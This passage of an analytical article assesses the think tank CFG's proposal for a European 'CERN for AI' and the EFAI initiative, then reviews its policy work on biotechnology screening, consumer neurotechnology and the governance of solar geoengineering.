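A hundred million chip-hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, whereas CFG wanted 400,000 chips. By the reasoning of its 2024 report, a half-measure like EFAI would achieve very little.

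But EFAI has a narrower aim than matching the leading companies. Its founders want to go beyond large language models and pursue research that is too slow for venture capital and too demanding for universities. CFG had made a similar argument about neglected approaches. EFAI will therefore test whether such research can succeed without a frontier lab's budget, which CFG doubted.

The two also differ on what the research is for. CFG wanted the initiative to concentrate on models that people can understand and control, and to take on security-sensitive work that other European programmes could not. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed early priorities that were mostly about new abilities, such as AI that acts independently or works in the physical world. A commitment to open science is also hard to reconcile with secret research.

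In its response to the Commission's consultation, CFG argued that another EU project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), could become the research hub of a CERN for AI. By October 2026 the Commission was using RAISE to collect pledges of models, computing power and data for scientists, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). The first donors included Nvidia and Google DeepMind. These donations help researchers but do little to make Europe less dependent on American technology.

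### The case against

The simplest objection is that Europe is too far behind. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than twice what CFG wanted over three years. Petropoulos and colleagues called this objection "defeatism" and pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just produced a strong model with relatively few resources. DeepSeek's success shows that a newcomer can catch up, but it also weakens the case for spending €30 billion, because CFG had argued that smaller efforts were bound to fail. The two sides disagree about how much good ideas can make up for a lack of chips.

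A second doubt is whether a public consortium can move fast enough. CFG's best example was EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, which was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EU auditors found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff in 2023 after missing its recruitment target, and CFG traced its administrative problems to unclear governance. CFG wanted the laboratory it proposed to have 3,000 staff. EFAI's record so far supports this doubt, since it launched in December instead of March as planned. CFG estimated that the cost of developing a frontier model was multiplying by 3.5 each year, and at that rate it more than doubled during the delay.

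Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, chose a quicker route. Its €125 million competition supports up to ten teams for two years, after which up to three winners should be ready to raise about €1 billion each. Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's competitions, said global competition was moving too fast to wait, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). A competition lets the organisers drop weak teams early, whereas CFG's laboratory would have to buy most of its chips before anyone knew whether its ideas worked. But the winners will answer to investors, and CFG argued for a public laboratory mainly on the grounds that investors neglect trustworthiness. The Commission is also running a contest that will fund one project to train a frontier model (European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026)).

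Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, commented on CFG's blueprint before publication. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he lists questions that the phrase "CERN for AI" leaves open, including whether to start afresh or build on existing companies. The blueprint answers most of them, such as who the members are and how they decide, but it has less on why a new institution would do better than public contracts with strict conditions for companies like Mistral.

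Others would rather spend the money on adopting AI. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that nineteen EU countries plan to direct over €10 billion to AI for industry. CFG had already argued that building AI in Europe and adopting it go together, because European firms hesitate to adopt AI they do not trust. It cited a Deloitte finding that organisations that trust AI are 26% more likely to use it. This is a correlation, and using AI may itself build trust. The finding also does not show that firms would trust a model more because a European public body had made it. If price or a shortage of skills is holding firms back, a new laboratory will not help them much.

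CFG's weakest answer was to the objection that another frontier laboratory would add to the race CFG complained about. Juijn and colleagues blamed competition between companies, and between the United States and China, for careless releases. CFG expected a non-profit to be free of the pressure to "release or perish". A non-profit may escape commercial pressure, but CFG promoted the project to governments as a way to catch up, and governments can also press for early results. President Macron said of Europe's AI effort at the December summit that "we can win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). The blueprint's safeguard is a framework of capability thresholds that trigger stricter security and limits on release. The politicians on the board would have the final say on releases, so whether the safeguard held would depend on them.

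Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, also criticised the blueprint. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, read Walsh as objecting to its authors' lack of academic credentials and defended them for working out the practical details. A lack of credentials is a poor reason to reject a plan, and the authors themselves called theirs a starting point after five months of research in a field with few experts.

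Some critics think the EU has been too timid. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, called for a large pan-European research centre and argued that the Commission's projects fall far short of one.

### Planning for several futures

The case for the laboratory depends on how AI develops. CFG uses foresight, the study of several possible futures, to find policies that do not rely on a single forecast. Juijn and colleagues took this approach on a small scale when they considered how the laboratory should use open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

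In the first scenario, companies release open models as good as the best closed ones. The laboratory would then build on those and train its own mainly to try new approaches. In the second, evidence emerges that the next generation of models could help someone make a biological weapon. Open releases of such models would have to stop, and the laboratory would train closed models under its stricter security. In the third, which combines the two, the laboratory starts with open models and later switches to closed development for its most dangerous work.

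The two levels of security make sense in all three scenarios, so the EU could commit to them early. But the laboratory needs far fewer chips if it can build on other people's models, so the full €30 billion budget is easiest to justify in the second scenario.

The situation in December 2026 is closest to the third. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, close enough for much research. But they are Chinese, whereas the supplier CFG worried about in this passage was Meta, which had restricted its licence in the EU. A European laboratory could now begin cheaply, but it would rely on Chinese companies to keep releasing their models.

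CFG's forecasts of AI capabilities have held up well. Juijn and colleagues expected highly capable autonomous agents within a few years, and agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also cited prediction-market forecasts that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which it did.

*Advanced AI: Possible futures* (2025) set out five scenarios for AI as a whole, and a later CFG report tested twenty policy options against all five. Such a test separates options that help in most futures from those that help only if AI advances at a certain speed. It cannot replace a judgement about how likely each scenario is, because an option that is mildly useful in every future may matter less than one that is vital in the most probable future. A CERN for AI would be difficult to score because it is most useful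 if progress is neither very fast nor stalled. If progress is very fast, the laboratory may open too late, and if progress stalls, Europe can probably buy what it needs from several suppliers.

### Who put the idea on the agenda

CFG claims that it helped move a CERN for AI to the top of the EU agenda, but others had proposed the idea before CFG published its first report on 4 September 2024. The German AI Association was calling for a "European CERN for AI" in 2021, according to The Decoder. In March 2024 the Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science", as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large-scale initiative on artificial intelligence* records. On 18 July 2024, a date given in CFG's own press release, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN. When CFG's report came out, The Next Web's *CERN for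 AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024) noted that the idea had already reached the top of the Commission.

CFG did not give von der Leyen the idea, and it has not hidden this. Its first report opens with a quotation from her, and it presented its *Roundtable lunch discussion on A.I. industrial policy* as a response to her proposal. It has been less fair to other groups. Reddel and Pataki wrote that earlier proposals had focused narrowly on the use of AI in science and academia, but the report they were promoting describes earlier plans, costing €25 billion to €110 billion, that commonly included research into safe and trustworthy AI.

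CFG added detail, which could have influenced officials. Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, commented on the blueprint, and CFG discussed the idea with EU institutions and national governments. But EFAI differs from the blueprint in its budget, founding members and legal form, where CFG's influence would be easiest to recognise. The features the two share, such as combining the resources of several countries and private partners, are too common to trace to one think tank.

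CFG also says its analysis of AI and jobs informed the Commission's 2025 *Strategic Foresight Report*. Even a direct citation would show only that officials used the analysis, not that it changed a policy.

CFG's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* makes the broader claim that InvestAI, the EU's plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, followed calls from CFG and other organisations. The plan includes €20 billion for very large computing centres, close to what CFG had asked for. But the Commission announced InvestAI in February 2025, about two weeks after the blueprint appeared, so only the 2024 report could have had much effect on it. By then many others were asking for the same thing, including Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, who had warned in September 2024 that Europe risked total dependence on foreign AI models.

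## Its work on biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions

CFG chooses technologies that are developing fast, have worldwide effects and lack clear rules. In its August 2026 summary, it describes the worldwide effects as an "asymmetric impact on a global scale", which presumably means that the technology lets a small group affect people everywhere.

CFG's three fields besides AI meet these criteria unevenly. Climate interventions could in theory let a single country cool the whole planet, and no global framework covers this. The technology hardly exists yet, but private funding for it is growing fast. Biotechnology is developing quickly, but the EU already regulates it under several laws, and CFG criticises both the overlaps and the gaps. Neurotechnology has a more specific gap, because medical device law generally doesn't cover a device that reads brain signals if its maker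 makes no medical claims for it.

### Biotechnology

CFG's main publication in this field is the Emerging Biotech Atlas, a guide for policymakers that it launched in November 2025. In *Introducing the Emerging biotechnology atlas*, CFG divides the field into six capabilities:

| Capability | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| See | Observing cells and molecules | Microscopes |
| Read | Turning biological information into data | DNA sequencing |
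| Write | Making genetic material | DNA synthesis |
| Edit | Changing existing genomes | The gene-editing tool CRISPR |
| Predict | Working out or designing the structure of molecules with AI | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |
| Assist | Helping human researchers with AI | Language models that propose experiments |

The order is roughly historical, since scientists had to see DNA before they could read it, and read it before they could write or edit it. CFG argues that the capabilities now speed each other up. An AI system can design a molecule, a laboratory can make and test it, and the results can improve the next design. CFG promised detailed articles on the last four capabilities and how the EU regulates them. By July 2026 it had published only the first, on writing DNA, in its *Emerging biotech atlas* series.

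CFG's biggest worry is that someone could order the DNA of a dangerous virus. In 2002 scientists built the poliovirus from DNA fragments they had bought by post. Some suppliers check orders voluntarily through an industry group, but CFG says in *Emerging biotech atlas part two* that this system has "gaps big enough to drive a virus through". The poliovirus experiment was done by trained scientists, so it doesn't show that an amateur could do the same. CFG also points to gene-editing kits that cost a few hundred dollars, but hobbyists use them to alter bacteria, which is much easier than building a virus.

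Mandatory screening would close some of these gaps, but its supporters still have to settle how it would work. *EU urged to consider DNA order screening to prevent an engineered pandemic*, a Science|Business article from January 2025, describes the choice between looking for risky sequences, looking for suspicious customers and doing both. The United States made screening a condition of federal funding. Velislava Petrova, then CFG's biotechnology director, doubted that this was enough of an incentive. A company with only private customers could ignore the condition, whereas a legal duty on every supplier would cover that company too.

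CFG responded to a Commission consultation later that year. Its *Submission to the public consultation for the European Biotech Act* is mostly about manufacturing and does not ask for such a duty. EU regulators approve a production process together with each product, so a company that uses one process for ten vaccines has to prove it ten times. CFG wanted regulators to assess the process once and then check only what is new about each product. It also proposed a network of 4–6 large hubs and 12–20 specialised sites where small companies could test production, because some of them wait 18 to 24 months for a suitable facility.

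On biosecurity, CFG called for "biosecurity-by-design" and "cyber-biosecurity". The first would make developers consider misuse from the start, for example as a condition of EU funding. The second would protect the computers that run biological production. In CFG's hypothetical example, hackers slightly change the temperature and nutrients in an AI-controlled vaccine plant, which weakens the vaccine and causes its clinical trial to fail. CFG proposed a new mechanism to link the EU's cybersecurity, medicines and health emergency bodies with the Commission's home affairs department. It mentioned DNA screening only as a global standard for the EU to promote.

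The Commission's proposal goes further on this point, classing synthetic DNA and RNA as "biotechnology products of concern" and proposing an EU-wide framework for them. When Euronews reported this in June 2026, no EU law regulated their purchase. CFG had discussed screening publicly months before it wrote its submission, so it probably left screening out as a matter of emphasis. But because of that omission, the submission was not the source of the Commission's strongest biosecurity measure.

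CFG's manufacturing proposals would also make biosecurity harder. CFG favours freeze-dried cell extracts that hospitals could use to make proteins in 8 to 10 hours, with AI software turning a genetic sequence into a production recipe. This would help in an epidemic, but it would let many more sites make biological products. CFG partly recognises the problem, since it wants screening standards to cover the software as well as DNA suppliers.

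The biotechnology industry had little reason to object to the rest of CFG's proposals, because its European association, EuropaBio, also asked for better coordination of biosecurity and for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new methods under a regulator's supervision. In a later *Submission to the Call for Evidence for the EU Biotech Act II*, CFG again concentrated on industrial capability and warned that China was moving faster to replace fossil-based products with biological ones.

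### Neurotechnology

CFG bases its case for acting on neurotechnology largely on a count of companies. Its *Neurotech consumer market atlas* (2025), by Laura Bernáez Timón and Virginia Mahieu, counted 271 companies as of January 2025 whose products directly record or stimulate the brain or nervous system. The count excluded large firms with other main businesses, such as Apple and the medical technology company Medtronic, as well as makers of cochlear implants and brain scanners. Bernáez Timón and Mahieu took the data from a commercial database and checked it against company websites, press releases and two investment databases.

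CFG classed a company as medical if it had regulatory approval for a medical device or a defined plan to get it, even if it also sold directly to consumers. It classed the rest as consumer companies. It counted 153 consumer companies and 118 medical ones, and consumer companies had been in the majority since about 2018. Almost two-thirds of the consumer companies used electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the head. Manufacturers have begun to build EEG into earbuds, headphones and glasses.

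Consumer firms make up 56% of the sector (153 of 271 companies), not the 60% that CFG emphasises and that Bernáez Timón repeated to the German Ethics Council in *Consumer neurotech* (2026). CFG's consumer category includes 31 makers of research tools, 27 companies that mainly analyse brain data and 11 that serve employers. Only 84 companies make wellness or gaming products, fewer than the 118 medical companies.

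Consumer companies are also much smaller, averaging 21 employees against 86, and have raised about a fifth as much money each. Nearly half have not launched a product. The dataset may include companies that have closed, and it contains only ten founded since 2023. CFG suggests this may be because investors are concentrating on fewer companies or because some new ones have not yet announced themselves. CFG still expects neurotechnology to reach the mass market, because large technology companies are filing patents and buying smaller firms. Apple, for example, could reach many consumers by putting brain sensors in its earbuds, even if there were few specialist start-ups.

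Some of the people consulted by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, were more doubtful. According to the ICO's *Annex B*, they thought companies would struggle to match existing users to new markets, which would hold back consumer uptake. They also warned that debates about new "neurorights" might distract regulators from problems they could already act on.

CFG's recommendations largely avoid the second criticism. It wants the EU to test whether the GDPR, the AI Act and the medical device rules can handle consumer products, and to turn voluntary international principles into enforceable standards. The problem is clearest in wellness, where products promise to "reduce stress in four minutes" without the clinical trials a medical device would need. CFG later examined the marketing of nearly 160 consumer companies and found that the unclear line between wellness and medicine hurts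 companies as well as customers.

CFG has brought two years of this research together in a white paper calling for an EU neurotechnology strategy. CFG also wants public support for the industry. In its Biotech Act submission, it repeated a proposal for a shared European platform of tested components, so that small companies would not each have to build their own costly research equipment. In a more recent report on "cognitive integrity", which goes beyond brain sensors, CFG argues that the EU regulates AI one system at a time, while harm to people's thinking can come from the combined effect of all the systems they use.

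### Climate interventions

Solar radiation modification (SRM) means cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight into space. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025) lists methods such as brightening clouds over the sea, making the ground more reflective and placing mirrors in space. The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft or balloons would release tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. SRM leaves the greenhouse gases in place, so it could only "mask" the warming, as the Royal Society puts it. It could reduce deaths from extreme heat, but could also damage the ozone layer and lead countries to blame each other for bad weather.

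CFG considers it "unacceptable" to use solar radiation modification now, but wants more research on it. In April 2026, EU foreign ministers called for applying the precautionary principle in full. CFG replied in *From moratorium to mandate* that a moratorium on deployment must not become a moratorium on research. The Commission's chief scientific advisers had taken a similar position in December 2024. CFG calculated that the EU had spent less than €7 million on aerosol injection research in over a decade, and said the EU could not detect another country's tests.

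CFG's main reason for urgency is that companies are already working on climate cooling. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, raised $60 million in 2025 for a cooling system it plans to sell to governments, but had not disclosed what its particles were made of. Make Sunsets, an American company, releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits". CFG concludes that without public research, governments would have to rely on evidence from companies selling the technology.

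#### SAFEGEOGOV

CFG began SAFEGEOGOV, its project on governing SRM, in June 2025 with partners including the University of Leeds and the OECD. ARIA's £56.8 million research programme on climate cooling funds the project, which looks about ten years ahead. CFG's *Introducing SAFEGEOGOV* promises several governance options rather than a single blueprint.

The team drafted scenarios and then revised them through interviews and workshops, including with people from countries vulnerable to climate change. Lavery and Scharf (2025), in *Strategic foresight on climate-changed futures*, described four starting points:

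- Warming continues, and the public in several badly hit countries demands SRM.
- Governments invest heavily in every available climate measure, including SRM research.
- Private companies lead the research and outdoor tests.
- One country prepares to deploy SRM alone. It might be a nuclear power, or a small state with private money and diplomatic allies.

CFG published the finished scenarios in October 2026 as *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches*. They are set in 2036 and come with a guide that officials can use to test their plans.

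Researchers disagree about how likely the last case is. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the climate. Competition between larger powers is a more plausible danger. Lazard argues in *Planetary Power* (2026) that states and companies increasingly see the field as a source of strategic advantage.

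CFG also ran three crisis simulations. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that sovereignty and strategic competition tended to matter more in the negotiations than the climate did, and that participants often overlooked the scientists. Simulations are weak evidence of what real governments would do. But if real negotiators behave the same way, CFG's argument for research is weaker, because better evidence will not help much if they ignore it. CFG's answer is to bring scientists into the discussion early, before a crisis lets security concerns take over.

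#### The dispute over research

About 500 academics have signed an open letter for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which opposes exploring SRM as a climate policy option. Opponents fear that even studying SRM will weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions. Legal Planet's *What if someone just does it?* (2021) records another fear, that research will start a "slippery slope" to deployment. Scientists, companies and officials who have spent years on a technology may come to want it used.

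Another objection is that SRM may be impossible to govern fairly, however much scientists learn about it. McLaren (2021), in *Clash of Geofutures and the Remaking of Planetary Order*, pointed out that climate models tend to assume a single global planner or some other rational decision-maker. Rival governments would behave differently, so the models may make SRM look safer than it would be. On this view, more modelling could mislead politicians.

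The opponents also have legal and political support. *Precaution means non-use* (2026), by researchers at the University of Amsterdam, argues that international law weighs against SRM. African states have called for non-use three times since 2023, and Pacific island nations have made similar calls. These countries are among the most exposed to climate change, so supporters of research cannot easily claim to speak for its victims. CFG says the EU should talk to these countries directly.

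In *Climate interventions*, CFG replies to the campaign that people confuse different kinds of research. It supports basic climate science, studies of SRM's risks and international assessments, but says that developing the technology needs its own debate and oversight. CFG argues that the campaign would stop public funding and balanced assessments by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, and push research towards less transparent donors. Future leaders would then know less when deciding on SRM or on how to deter another country from using it.

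The argument about private donors is convincing against a ban on public research alone, but weaker against an agreement that also stopped companies, if enough countries joined. CFG's separation of research from development is also hard to maintain in outdoor experiments. A test of how particles behave in the stratosphere helps scientists judge the risks but also helps engineers design a working system. CFG cannot avoid this problem because it accepts carefully selected field experiments with public input, according to its *Policymakers' FAQ*.

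Still, research need not lead to deployment. *Step up geoengineering research, EU science advisers recommend*, another Science|Business article, recalls that Harvard researchers cancelled a balloon test in Sweden in 2021 after local objections. People can only object to tests they know about, which is a good argument for the public research registry and stratospheric monitoring that CFG wants. Both would also help governments catch violations of a non-use agreement.

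### The Incubator

CFG created its Incubator in 2025 for short projects that do not fit its four programmes. A successful project can grow into a programme or attract its own donors.

The first, Tech & the Planet, is about the energy use of data centres, which CFG describes as one of Europe's fastest-growing sources of electricity demand. Governments are making decisions about AI infrastructure and power grids that will last for decades, and CFG thinks they lack the tools to see where their AI plans conflict with their climate goals. The project is developing scenarios and practical guidance on how to power AI without making Europe dependent on fossil fuels. It also considers who bears the burden, since a data centre uses local water, land and electricity, while its owners and users may be far away.

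The project is also relevant to CFG's plan for a CERN for AI, because the laboratory's chips would add to the energy demand that CFG, through Tech & the Planet, wants Europe to meet from clean sources.
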